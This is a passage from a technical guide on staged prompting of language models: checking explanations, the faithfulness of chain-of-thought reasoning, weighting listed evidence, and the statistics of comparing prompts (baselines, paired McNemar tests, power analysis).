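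2. This justification contains two claims that the user can check separately: 9791 is divisible by 13, and it is divisible by 751.
3. In a new session, the user asks "Is 9791 divisible by 13? Answer with either Yes or No." GPT-4 says no. It also says no for 751.
4. The user adds true claims of the same form as a control, a step missing from the original experiment. Since 13 × 751 is actually 9763, a suitable question is whether 9763 is divisible by 13. If the model says no to this as well, its earlier rejections are worth little.
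5. If the model passes the control, the user discards the justification and asks the original question again, this time with the working before the answer.

Rejecting the claimed factors does not prove that 9791 is prime, because it might have others. The model would have to rule out all 25 primes up to the number's square root, which is just under 99. 9791 is in fact prime. A claim that passes the check can still be false. GPT-4 said that Senator Willis Smith had attended Dartmouth College and confirmed this when asked separately, but he did not go there.

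The new conversation keeps the original answer out of the prompt, but the evidence that this helps is modest. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were right. A review in a new session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly lower than the new session's score. Even in the new session, more than two thirds of the complaints matched no planted error, so a general request for a review can't replace specific questions.

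If the claims concern a document, checking them against the document is better than asking the model. On the synthetic questions, Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers and took the first whose explanation matched the passage. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

### What an explanation does not show

Even an explanation that comes before the answer may have had no effect on it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tests this by cutting the reasoning off after each sentence and asking for the answer. If the model already gives its final answer, the remaining sentences probably did not determine it. A model's answer can also differ from the one its reasoning reached. In an example from *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025), a model's intermediate text tentatively concluded that Freddie Keppard founded the Red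 Hot Peppers, but its final answer was Fred Hager.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of individual steps. Let V(s) be the probability that the model reaches a particular final answer when it continues from the text s. The importance of a step is the change that it makes to this probability:

importance = V(text up to and including the step) − V(text before the step)

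To estimate V, Du and colleagues had the model continue 50 times from each point in its reasoning and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given. They used small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on 180 mathematics problems. In one solution, the model wrote two similar remarks about a possible mistake. The remark about the problem setup had no effect, but the one about a point's coordinates uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of reaching the correct final answer from about 52% to 94%.

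Such steps were rare. In the smallest model with thinking mode off, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the probability by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues then asked language models to find these steps from the text alone. The best model scored one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Models trained for the task did better, but mainly on solutions with a wrong final answer. In wrong solutions, 55 to 60% of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest were important, compared with only 8 to 16% in correct solutions.

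People also find it difficult to tell which steps in a reasoning text influenced later ones. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), participants asked to identify these steps were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority choice was right only 42% of the time.

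A step with no measured importance may still be necessary. If a calculation is so routine that the model would do it in nearly every continuation, writing it down barely changes the probability of success, but the model may still need the result. Similarly, with thinking mode on, 61% of solutions were likely to succeed from the first step, compared with 24% without it. The model wrote new reasoning in each continuation, so this increase doesn't show that the reasoning was unnecessary.

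Another experiment by Du and colleagues gives clearer evidence that a model can write out reasoning that doesn't influence its answer. They asked the smallest model, in thinking mode, to judge whether people had behaved wrongly in 100 everyday conflicts. Without a hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one important step. When the prompt suggested that the person was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of the responses contained such a step. The model still wrote out its reasoning in most cases, but the hint had largely determined the answer.

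Asking for an explanation first is still useful to someone who only wants more correct answers, because it can raise accuracy even when the explanation is not a true account of how the answer arose. When text-davinci-002 explained before answering Ye and Durrett's synthetic questions, its accuracy rose by 15 points, yet about 8% of its explanations were false and 15% did not support the answer. An explanation can also help people predict a model's behaviour. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes cases where this worked because the explanation stated a criterion that the model also applied to the next question. But showing that a particular fact changed the answer requires removing or altering that fact and asking again, as Gekhman and colleagues did with the kings of Nepal.

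## Combining the listed items, and the error of weighting them equally

The first stage often produces a list whose items support different answers. One item may be nearly decisive while several others barely matter. Equal weighting gives every item the same influence on the answer, whatever its value as evidence.

Equal weighting can arise in two ways. In some methods, a program scores each item separately and combines the scores by a fixed rule, as when Menon and Vondrick averaged CLIP's scores over all the descriptions of a category. The equal weights are then a design choice that anyone can change. In an ordinary staged prompt, the model reads its own list and writes an answer. If it weights the items equally, nobody chose that rule, and the output doesn't show it. Researchers have measured the effect of equal weights in programs many times, but the evidence on whether models weight the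 items in their own lists equally is indirect.

### A worked example

Suppose a case is equally likely to be A or B, and the model has listed five features, all of them present. One favours A by 20 to 1, and the other four favour B by 1.5 to 1 each. Counting votes gives B, four to one. Multiplying the likelihood ratios gives the opposite answer:

odds of A against B = 20 / (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5) = 20 / 5.06 ≈ 4

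The probability of A is therefore about 80%. Multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms, so each item should be weighted by the logarithm of its ratio. The strong feature should then count as much as about 7.4 weak ones, so it would take eight weak features to outweigh it.

The calculation assumes that the features are independent once the answer is fixed. In other words, among cases of A, seeing one feature must not change the chance of seeing another, and the same must hold for B. The general rule for two features is

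LR(f₁ and f₂) = LR(f₁) × LR(f₂ given f₁)

If f₂ only restates f₁, then f₂ is certain to be present whenever f₁ is, under either option. Its likelihood ratio given f₁ is therefore 1, and it should not change the comparison between the options.

For example, suppose a photograph seems to show shaggy throat feathers, which favour a raven over a crow by 8 to 1, and a fan-shaped tail, which favours a crow by 4 to 1. (Both figures are invented.) Together they favour the raven by 2 to 1. Suppose the list also contains "tail feathers all about the same length", which describes the same fan shape. Multiplying all three ratios counts the tail twice and favours the crow by 2 to 1. The repeated item also distorts a simple vote, turning a tie into a two-to-one win for the crow. Better estimates of each item's strength would not fix this, because each ratio is correct on its own.

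### Whether models count votes in their own lists

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) used models' choices to infer how the models weigh competing considerations. They assembled 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations, and labelled whether each recommendation promotes, violates or does not affect each of four values: the patient's autonomy, benefit to the patient, avoidance of harm, and justice. In one dilemma, holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily promotes benefit and avoids harm but violates autonomy and justice.

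The researchers coded the labels as +1, −1 and 0. For each value, they subtracted the second recommendation's code from the first's to get a difference Δ. They then fitted four weights to each model's choices:

log-odds of choosing the first recommendation = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

For 10 of 12 models and 11 of 25 physicians, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that all four weights were equal. These rates are not directly comparable because the models answered each case ten times and the physicians only once.

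The result is evidence against the idea that models weight all considerations equally by default. But the models did not write a list first, and they did not see the labels. A model could weight values unequally when it answers freely and still count entries when it works from a list. The estimated weights also depend on the labels, and pairs of physicians who relabelled the cases agreed on only 59% of the labels.

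The study shows that a balanced list is weak evidence of how a model will decide. The models often mentioned values on both sides of a dilemma, yet 11 of the 12 gave the same recommendation all ten times in at least half of the cases. The physicians were much more divided, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same recommendation.

In Yu and colleagues' question about the magnifying glass, Phi-3 based its answer on one late item in its list instead of counting each item as an equal vote.

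To test for this error directly, an experimenter can give the model a list with one feature that favours A by 20 to 1 and a varying number of features that each favour B by 1.5 to 1, stating how common each feature is under both options. A model that counts the features on each side switches to B once there are two weak features, while a model that multiplies the ratios stays with A until there are eight. The experimenter should shuffle the list between attempts so that the strong feature is not always first.

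### The best single item, the average and the product

Liu and colleagues compared three ways to combine knowledge statements. For T5 on the QASC science questions, q₀ is the question alone, and q₁ to q_M are the versions with one statement each, up to 20. The three rules score an option a as follows:

best single statement: max p(a | qₘ), over m from 0 to M

average: Σ p(a | qₘ), over the same m

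product: Π p(a | qₘ), over the same m

The sum and the average choose the same option, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. On the 926 development questions, accuracy was 58.32% with the best single statement, 56.26% with the average and 55.94% with the product. It was 48.16% without statements, so averaging or multiplying still gave most of the gain.

The product came last because p(a | qₘ), unlike the likelihood ratios multiplied in the worked example, already includes the model's leaning from the question alone. Multiplying 21 of these probabilities therefore counts that leaning 21 times.

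Suppose the model, given only the question, assigns a probability of 0.6 to a wrong answer and 0.4 to the right one. Nineteen statements are irrelevant and leave these probabilities unchanged, while one raises the right answer to 0.99. Multiplying the probabilities favours the wrong answer by 1.5²⁰ / 99, or about 34 to 1. Averaging them also favours it, by 0.57 to 0.43. Only using the best single statement gives the right answer. Multiplying would also work if each probability were first divided by the answer's probability without a statement, because irrelevant statements would then contribute a factor of 1.

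For image classification, averaging the scores of a category's descriptions worked better than taking the highest score. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods on 11 datasets, using CLIP with GPT-3's descriptions. Mean accuracy was 56.05% with the average, 54.74% with the maximum and 55.01% with category names alone. The average did better on every dataset except pets, where it scored 86.54% and the maximum scored 88.03%. Satellite images contributed most to the difference, and without them the average leads by 0.8 points instead of 1.3.

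The two experiments probably gave different results because their items contribute in different ways. In QASC, one relevant statement can change T5's probabilities sharply while the others do little, so averaging dilutes its effect. CLIP's scores are noisy, and every caption includes the category name, so all the scores partly measure the same thing. Averaging them cancels some of the noise, whereas taking the maximum picks the caption whose score happens to be too high. Roth and colleagues also attribute most of the gain to averaging over several captions. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation is a conjecture. Both rules are easy to test on a sample of labelled questions.

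### Checklists for model judges

Developers often use one language model to judge another's replies. The judge works from a checklist of criteria and decides whether the reply meets each one. A program then adds up the verdicts:

score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_K v_K

Here v is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights w add up to 1. Uniform weights are each 1/K. The judge's checklist has the same structure as a first-stage list, so research on these weights is useful for staged prompts too. Two papers from October 2026 replace the uniform weights.

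*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both problems from the worked example. In one case, a reply that names the wrong capital of France has a heading and a friendly closing, so it outscores a reply that names Paris. In another, a reply about longer opening hours gains three points for one recommendation because three criteria overlap, and beats a reply that explains both benefits and drawbacks.

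Their method asks a model, for every pair of criteria, which one matters more for the question at hand. It asks in both orders and accepts a verdict only if the two answers agree. In a table of the verdicts, entry aᵢⱼ is a fixed ratio α if criterion i matters more, 1/α if j does, and 1 otherwise. The weights are the table's principal eigenvector, the set of positive numbers w for which multiplying the table by w gives w times a constant. When the verdicts are consistent, each aᵢⱼ equals wᵢ / wⱼ. If they are too inconsistent, the model repeats the comparisons with its earlier reasons in view.

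Suppose the checklist for a question about the capital of France has three criteria: the correct city, a heading and a friendly closing. If the city matters more than the other two, which matter equally, and α is 3, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A reply with only the correct city then scores 0.6, while a reply with only the heading and closing scores 0.4. With uniform weights, the first reply would lose by one third to two thirds.

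The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with uniform weights on six benchmarks where the judge has to pick the reply people preferred. All methods used the same criteria and verdicts.

| How the weights were obtained | Average change | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Model states numerical weights for the whole list | +0.2 | −0.9 to +0.8 |
| Model compares all pairs in one request per order | +0.9 | −0.4 to +3.5 |
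| Model assigns coarse importance levels | +1.5 | +0.1 to +2.6 |
| Average of weights stated in repeated requests | +1.5 | +0.5 to +3.6 |
| Program lowers the weights of correlated criteria | +1.7 | +0.9 to +2.7 |
| Model compares each pair in separate requests | +2.6 | +1.3 to +4.2 |

Asking the model for numbers barely helped. Reducing the weight of correlated criteria, without judging their importance, achieved almost two thirds of the full method's gain, so double counting may have been a large part of the problem with uniform weights. Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may make their method look slightly better than it is, although accuracy varied little when α was at least 2.

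*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each criterion by how certain the judge is of its verdict. In its example, an anxious person asks for interview advice. The judge wrongly credits a curt reply with an empathetic tone, and this one doubtful verdict puts the curt reply ahead of a warm one, by four criteria to three.

Pan and colleagues measure the judge's certainty by giving it each criterion in six wordings and recording how much its verdicts agree. They compare the result with about 2,000 verdicts for which they know the right answer. A criterion gets a low weight if few of those verdicts were as uncertain or as wrong.

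They report consistent gains on five benchmarks. The simpler certainty-based methods they used for comparison had uneven results. One of these weighted each criterion by the agreement among repeated samples. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.1% on precise instruction following, hardly changed on RubricBench (78.0% and 78.1%) and fell from 72.9% to 71.1% on RM-Bench.

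Weighting criteria by the judge's certainty alone corrects for unreliable verdicts but not for trivial criteria. A judge can be sure that a reply has a heading, so that criterion would have more influence than whether the advice is sound, which is harder to judge.

A third paper, *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found little benefit from more elaborate weighting. It used criteria written by experts and kept the judge's verdicts fixed while changing how the scores were combined. The three alternatives were lowering the weights of correlated criteria, grouping the criteria into a tree and combining scores branch by branch, and doing both. With one judge, all three scored 0.6 to 1.0 points below the starting method. With another, the correlation adjustment gained 0.27 points and both tree versions lost 1.67.

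The starting method already scored each criterion's importance from 1 to 5, so this result does not support equal weighting. It suggests that simple importance scores are enough when experts have written the criteria. The same correlation adjustment gained 1.7 points over uniform weights in Yang and colleagues' comparison. It may have had less to correct here because expert criteria probably overlap less than generated ones, but the two experiments also differ in their judges and benchmarks.

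### Why equal weights often work

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known case for equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In the examples he discussed, such as predicting how well graduate students would do, formulas that put a handful of measurements on a common scale and added them up predicted better than expert judges. On new cases, these formulas often did about as well as ones with weights fitted by regression, and sometimes better. Fitted weights partly reflect accidents of the sample, especially a small one, and equal weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated from the sample.

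A short calculation shows why the exact weights often matter little. Take k uncorrelated items on the same scale, with ideal weights w₁ to w_k. The correlation between the equally weighted sum and the ideal sum is

r = Σw / √(k × Σw²)

For three items with ideal weights of 3, 2 and 1, the correlation r between the equally weighted sum and the ideally weighted sum is 0.93, so the two sums rank most cases in nearly the same order. Positive correlations among the items usually raise r further. But in the worked example, where the ideal weights are 3.00 for the strong feature and 0.41 for each weak one, r is only 0.67.

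Equal weights therefore fail when one item is much stronger than the rest, when several items repeat one fact, or when many items are irrelevant or point the wrong way. Dawes's formulas avoided the last problem because people who knew the subject had chosen the measurements and knew which direction each one pointed. A generated list is not guaranteed to contain relevant items that point the right way. Most of the Llama 2 descriptions that Esfandiarpoor and Bach inspected were correct, but few helped to tell the options apart.

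Psychologists have also studied "take-the-best", a rule that ignores most of the evidence. It checks the most reliable cue first and, if that cue favors one option, chooses that option. Another simple rule, "tallying", counts the cues on each side. *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) cites three decades of research in which such rules match or beat strategies that use every cue. Both rules are simple, but in the worked example take-the-best chooses A and tallying chooses B, so simplicity alone is no reason to prefer equal weights. When a single item may be decisive, a person who cannot estimate every item's strength can still ask which item is strongest and check whether the answer agrees with it.

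### Position effects

The order of items or options in a prompt can influence the answer, even though order is not evidence. Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* reports that ChatGPT consistently favours the first option when it evaluates choices. A first-stage list can add to this effect if it describes all of one option's features before the other's.

Running the second stage in both orders reveals the problem. If the model picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first, its answers reflect the order and give no reason to prefer either option. This is why Yang and colleagues count disagreement between the two orders as a tie. With more than two options, a practical substitute is to shuffle them several times and combine the answers. Each additional order requires another second-stage request, but the list can stay the same.

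A strong item could gain or lose influence by coming first in the list. Shuffling the options does not remove such order effects, so a test for them should shuffle the items separately.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to edit the list before the second stage, removing items that fit all the options about equally and merging items that restate one fact. In Roth and colleagues' experiments, descriptions lowered accuracy on car models from 58.54% to 57.08%. The researchers suspect that similar models received the same generic descriptions, such as those for a BMW, which made them harder to tell apart.

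Cleaning the list takes one more request, or a few minutes of reading if a person does it. The model may merge two facts that are related but not identical. For example, a heavy bill and a large body partly overlap as evidence for a raven, but the second still adds some information. An item that is useless for one pair of options may be useful for another, so a list for many options needs a separate check for each pair.

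**Asking for weights.** For a short list, coarse levels are a better choice than exact numbers, given Yang and colleagues' results. The request could read:

> For each feature, state which option it favours and whether it does so strongly, moderately or slightly. Mark any feature that does not separate the options. If two features describe the same fact, treat them as one.

This adds one request, or several if the user repeats it and averages the levels. The user can put the levels in the second request, or assign each level a ratio, such as 10, 3 and 1.5, and multiply the ratios in a program. These ratios are only a starting point, and the user can check whether they are too high on a few labelled questions. The program will always apply the weights, whereas a model that reads "strongly" may still weight every item equally.

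Comparing each pair of items in a separate request produced the largest gain in the table, but it takes many requests. A list of K items needs K(K − 1) requests to compare every pair in both orders, which is 20 for five items and 90 for ten. Inconsistent verdicts require another full round. The extra requests are easier to justify when the same list serves many cases, as with a checklist for judging replies to one question. Yang and colleagues also warn that a model may not know which criteria matter in specialised fields such as medicine.

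*Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) combines answers from several imperfect prompts. One prompt turns a statement into a question, such as "Did John go to the park?", and another answers it. Varying the wording and examples produces three to six answers per case. A majority vote gives every prompt the same weight and works best when the prompts are about equally accurate and make independent errors. Neither condition held in the paper's tests. The best and worst of five prompts differed in accuracy by about 10 to 12 points. For a typical pair of prompts, both were wrong on about 40% of the cases where at least one was wrong, compared with 25% for two independent prompts that are each right 60% of the time.

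Their remedy is weak supervision, which estimates the prompts' accuracies and shared errors from patterns of agreement across many cases, without needing to know the correct answers. They also tested a vote weighted using 1,000 labelled cases. Across the 15 tasks on which they compared these methods with GPT-Neo-6B, average accuracy was 69.2% with a majority vote, 68.6% with the weights from labelled cases and 70.1% with weak supervision.

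Most of weak supervision's small average advantage came from one task, RTE, which asks whether a statement follows from a passage. It scored 74.7% there, against 66.0% for the majority vote and 71.4% for the labelled weights. Without its estimate of shared errors, it scored 65.1%, so the gain came from correcting for those errors. Across the other 14 tasks, its average lead over the majority vote was about 0.4 points.

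Weak supervision needs no labels, but it needs many cases that go through the same set of prompts. Arora and colleagues used the unlabelled test questions and 1,000 others. Weak supervision cannot weight a list that the model writes for a single question, because there is no record of how often the items on that list agree with one another.

**Fitting weights to the model's own estimates.** *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) fits a weight for each factor that a model lists. For a decision such as whether to build a charging station at a given place, the model writes sentences about situations that favour each outcome, then summarises them as factors with possible values. The model judges which outcome each value supports, and the method drops factors that support neither, such as the colour of a vehicle.

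The method then draws 128 random combinations of values and asks the model how likely the outcome is under each, on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". It adjusts the strength pⱼ of each value until the following formula comes close to the model's estimates:

P(outcome | all values) = Πpⱼ / (Πpⱼ + Π(1 − pⱼ))

This formula is the multiplication from the worked example, with even starting odds and the ratios written as probabilities. For example, a strength of 0.75 corresponds to a ratio of 3. The formula also assumes that the factors are independent, so it still counts restated factors more than once.

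Feng and colleagues compared the fitted strengths with two simpler rules. One used the share of factors that support an outcome, which is the same as counting votes. The other used the formula but gave every supporting value a strength of 0.75. The table shows accuracy on three sets of two-way decisions.

| Model and task | Counting votes (%) | Fixed strength (%) | Fitted strengths (%) | Chain of thought (%) |
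|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, order of events | 68.9 | 65.5 | 74.3 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, planning | 66.5 | 65.7 | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, common sense | 85.4 | 86.7 | 92.3 | 90.8 |
| Llama-2-70B, order of events | 72.8 | 73.4 | 73.9 | 71.5 |
| Llama-2-70B, planning | 72.3 | 72.7 | 74.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama-2-70B, common sense | 86.8 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 93.8 |

With Llama-3.1, fitted strengths beat vote counting by 5 to 7 points, and the improvement came from letting the strengths differ. Multiplying with a fixed strength brought no such gain, as one would expect, because if every factor has a ratio of 3, the side with more factors wins and the result is close to a vote.

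The gain over chain of thought was less than two points with Llama-3.1, and chain of thought did clearly better on two tasks with Llama-2, so a user who only wants an answer could reasonably try chain of thought first. All these scores exclude cases where the description matched none of the listed factors, and the method has no answer for those cases.

Fitting the strengths takes at least 128 requests for each type of decision, plus those that produce the factors and match them to a case. The fitted strengths then work for any new case of the same type. Fitting needs no labelled cases because it uses the model's own estimates, but if the model consistently overrates a factor, the fitted strength will be too high.

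**Fitting weights to labelled cases.** Cases with known answers can expose weighting mistakes. The user records which items are present in each case and fits one weight per item, for example by logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of an answer from a weighted sum. The same list must apply to every case, as with a set of features for telling ravens from crows. If the model writes new statements for each question, the items don't recur across cases, so their weights can't be fitted.

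As Dawes argued, fitted weights may do worse than equal ones when there are many items and few labelled cases. Even with 1,000 labels, Arora and colleagues' weighted vote did slightly worse on average than the majority vote, though it weighted prompts rather than listed features and did not account for shared errors. The user should therefore hold some labelled cases out of the fitting and keep the fitted weights only if they beat equal weights on those cases.

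## Measuring the gain: baselines, sample size and paired tests

Testing fitted weights on labelled cases held back from the fitting shows whether they are worth using, and the staged prompt as a whole needs the same kind of check. Its gain is its accuracy minus another prompt's accuracy on the same questions. The gain depends on which prompt is used for comparison, which questions are sampled, how both prompts are worded and how a program extracts the answers. An experimenter should settle all of these before looking at the final result.

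### The order of the comparison

1. Write the plain prompt, choose the model's settings and decide how to score replies. The plain prompt deserves some work too, at least until nearly every reply contains an answer that the scoring program can read.
2. Divide the questions at random into a development set and a test set.
3. Develop the staged prompt on the development set and keep a record of every version.
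4. Write several wordings of both prompts, perhaps five of each.
5. Run them all once on the test set, and record for every question whether each prompt got it right.

If the experimenter revises the staged prompt after seeing the test results, the test set has become part of the development set, and the revised prompt needs to be tested on new questions. Writing the plan down beforehand makes such changes visible. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, offers a protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations this way. It is unrelated to the PREP prompting method.

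The most recent official advice on dividing the questions is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by NAAIMES, a network of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union that work on measuring advanced AI. It suggests two to five questions for trying things out by hand, 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final test, but notes that the right split depends on the case. Those shares often leave too few test questions for comparing two prompts. With 500 questions, the final test would have 100 to 150, enough to detect only large gains. Developing on 100 and testing on 400 would usually be better.

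### How choosing the best prompt inflates the gain

NAAIMES calls tuning on the questions used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do. For example, suppose a test has 100 questions, and the model always gets 40 right and 20 wrong, whatever the prompt. On each of the other 40, every prompt has an independent 50% chance of being right. Every prompt then has a true accuracy of 60%, so no staged prompt is better than the plain one.

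The number of right answers still varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.2. An experimenter who tries 20 staged prompts and reports the best will report about 66% on average, a false gain of six points. On new questions, the same prompt would average 60% again. The table gives the average false gain, with the same proportions of easy, hard and uncertain questions throughout.

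| Staged prompts tried | 100 test questions | 1,000 test questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 7.9 | 2.5 |

Trying different temperatures, numbers of statements or rules for combining them has the same effect as trying different prompts. A significance test on the best-scoring attempt does not solve the problem, because one of 20 attempts may well pass by luck. The experimenter can divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of attempts, which gives 0.0025 here, but using a fresh test set is simpler and wastes less of the data.

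### Which baselines to include

The first baseline is the plain prompt, and the second is a generic cue such as "think step by step". If the staged prompt does no better than the cue, asking for facts or distinguishing descriptions has not helped more than letting the model write. For a model trained to reason, the plain prompt in thinking mode serves the same purpose as the cue.

The measured gain can depend heavily on whether the baseline is the plain prompt or chain of thought. With GPT-4 on physics questions, step-back prompting gained 15 points over the plain prompt but less than two over chain of thought. On CommonsenseQA, the plain prompt was the stronger baseline, and PREP's lead was 0.7 points over it and 4.5 over chain of thought. The fair comparison is with whichever baseline does best on the development set.

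A model's score on direct questions can depend on how its answer is read. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, tested open models on multiple-choice questions about small networks. In one condition, they took the option letter with the highest probability at the start of the reply. In another, they added "ANSWER:" after the prompt and read the letter there. In a third, the model could reason before the answer line. The table shows the accuracy in each condition and the resulting gain from reasoning.

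| Model | First token (%) | Answer line (%) | Reasoning, then answer line (%) | Gain over first token | Gain over answer line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 71 | 80 | 90 | 19 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 63 | 75 | 18 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 75 | 79 | 91 | 16 | 12 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 78 | 84 | 90 | 12 | 6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 71 | 81 | 92 | 21 | 11 |

Between a quarter and a half of the apparent gain came from reading the answer in a different place. A plain prompt and a staged prompt should therefore end with the same answer line. In an extreme case of the same problem, Kojima and colleagues' gain on StrategyQA disappeared when the closing phrase was changed.

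The third baseline is repeated sampling at equal cost. Suppose the first stage takes a 100-token question as input and outputs 180 tokens, and the second stage takes 300 tokens as input and outputs 10. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the staged prompt costs as much as 400 + 5 × 190 = 1,350 input tokens. A plain prompt with 100 input tokens and 10 output tokens costs as much as 150 input tokens, so the same money buys nine plain answers.

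The experimenter should combine the nine answers by majority vote, because pass@k would give credit for a right answer even if the user couldn't tell which one it was. If the model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a vote over nine independent answers is right about 73% of the time. If the model's accuracy is only 40%, the vote's is 27%. So voting strengthens whatever the model already tends to answer, and a staged prompt that beats the vote has changed that tendency on at least some questions.

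These baselines don't show whether the content of the first stage matters or only its length, which requires controls such as filler text.

### The paired test

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 test questions correctly with the plain prompt and 72 with the staged prompt. The strength of the evidence for this 12-point gain depends on how many answers changed between the two prompts. The table shows two ways to get these scores.

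| | Few changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both prompts right | 52 | 42 |
| Only the staged prompt right (gained) | 20 | 30 |
| Only the plain prompt right (lost) | 8 | 18 |
| Both prompts wrong | 20 | 10 |
| Approximate 95% interval for the gain | 2 to 22 points | −1 to 25 points |
| Exact two-sided p | 0.036 | 0.11 |

A paired test uses only the questions on which exactly one prompt is right, since the others say nothing about which prompt is better. If the two prompts were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. In the first case there are 28 such questions, and the test asks how often 28 fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as 20 to 8:

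p = 2 × [C(28, 0) + C(28, 1) + … + C(28, 8)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.036

This is the exact form of McNemar's test. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the first result is significant. The second isn't, because 48 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 18 about 11% of the time. A test that treated the two scores as separate samples would give p ≈ 0.07 in both cases, so it wouldn't distinguish them. McNemar's test needs the results for each question, so it can't be run from published accuracies alone.

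The exact form of the paired test matters most when few answers change. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates this with 20 cases, of which a new method fixes eight and breaks one. The gain is 35 points, but the test uses only the nine cases whose results changed and gives p ≈ 0.04. The common chi-squared approximation, without a correction for small numbers, would give about 0.02.

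Running five wordings of each prompt on 100 questions produces 500 pairs of results, but the pairs are not independent, because a question that is easy in one wording is usually easy in the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions. Here, a program would draw 100 questions at random from the 100, with repeats allowed, and include the results for all five wordings of each question drawn. It would then calculate the average gain and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these averages form an interval for the gain. The paper also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

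### Why small question sets cannot settle small gains

The number of questions required depends on the gain g and on the share d of questions on which exactly one prompt is right. For an 80% chance of a significant result, it is approximately

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − g²))² / g²

| True gain | Share of questions where only one prompt is right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points | 28% | 150 |
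| 12 points | 48% | 260 |
| 5 points | 20% | 630 |
| 2 points | 20% | 3,900 |
| 2 points | 10% | 2,000 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many questions if the share stays the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, to check whether a question set can test a hypothesis.

In *RDF-Based Structured Quality Assessment Representation of Multilingual LLM Evaluations* (2025), two models differed by 14.3 points on one set of German questions, with a p-value of 0.39 and an interval of about 25 points on either side. These figures match a set of 28 questions in which one model did better on eight and the other on four. The result is compatible with a large advantage for either model.

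Larger test sets can measure much smaller differences. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared three prompts for classifying scanned documents. With 1,001 documents, it could measure differences between prompts to within 1.2 to 2.4 points, and with 38,377, to within about 0.35 points. But even a large set can fail to show which of two models is better. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared two models that gave different results on 241 questions. One model did better on 121 of them and the other on 120. Confirming a difference that small would take about 2.4 million questions.

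A small change can also be statistically significant if few answers change in the opposite direction. *FutureBench* (2026) measured how often models adopt a false answer. A different prompt raised DeepSeek-V3's rate by only 1.9 percentage points on 902 questions. The model newly adopted the false answer on 22 questions and stopped adopting it on five, which gives a p-value of 0.002.

### Sensitivity to wording and format

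A significant paired test shows that the result probably holds for similar questions with those exact prompts, but not that it holds for other wordings. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only details such as capital letters, spacing, separators and option numbering. Across 53 tasks, the best and worst of ten formats differed by a median of 7.5 points. The largest difference, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

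The same format changes could also reverse a comparison between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other model led by at least two points in a second format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, McNemar tests on 1,000 questions found both leads statistically significant. Each test was correct for its own format, but anyone who tried only one format would have confidently drawn a conclusion that the second format contradicted.

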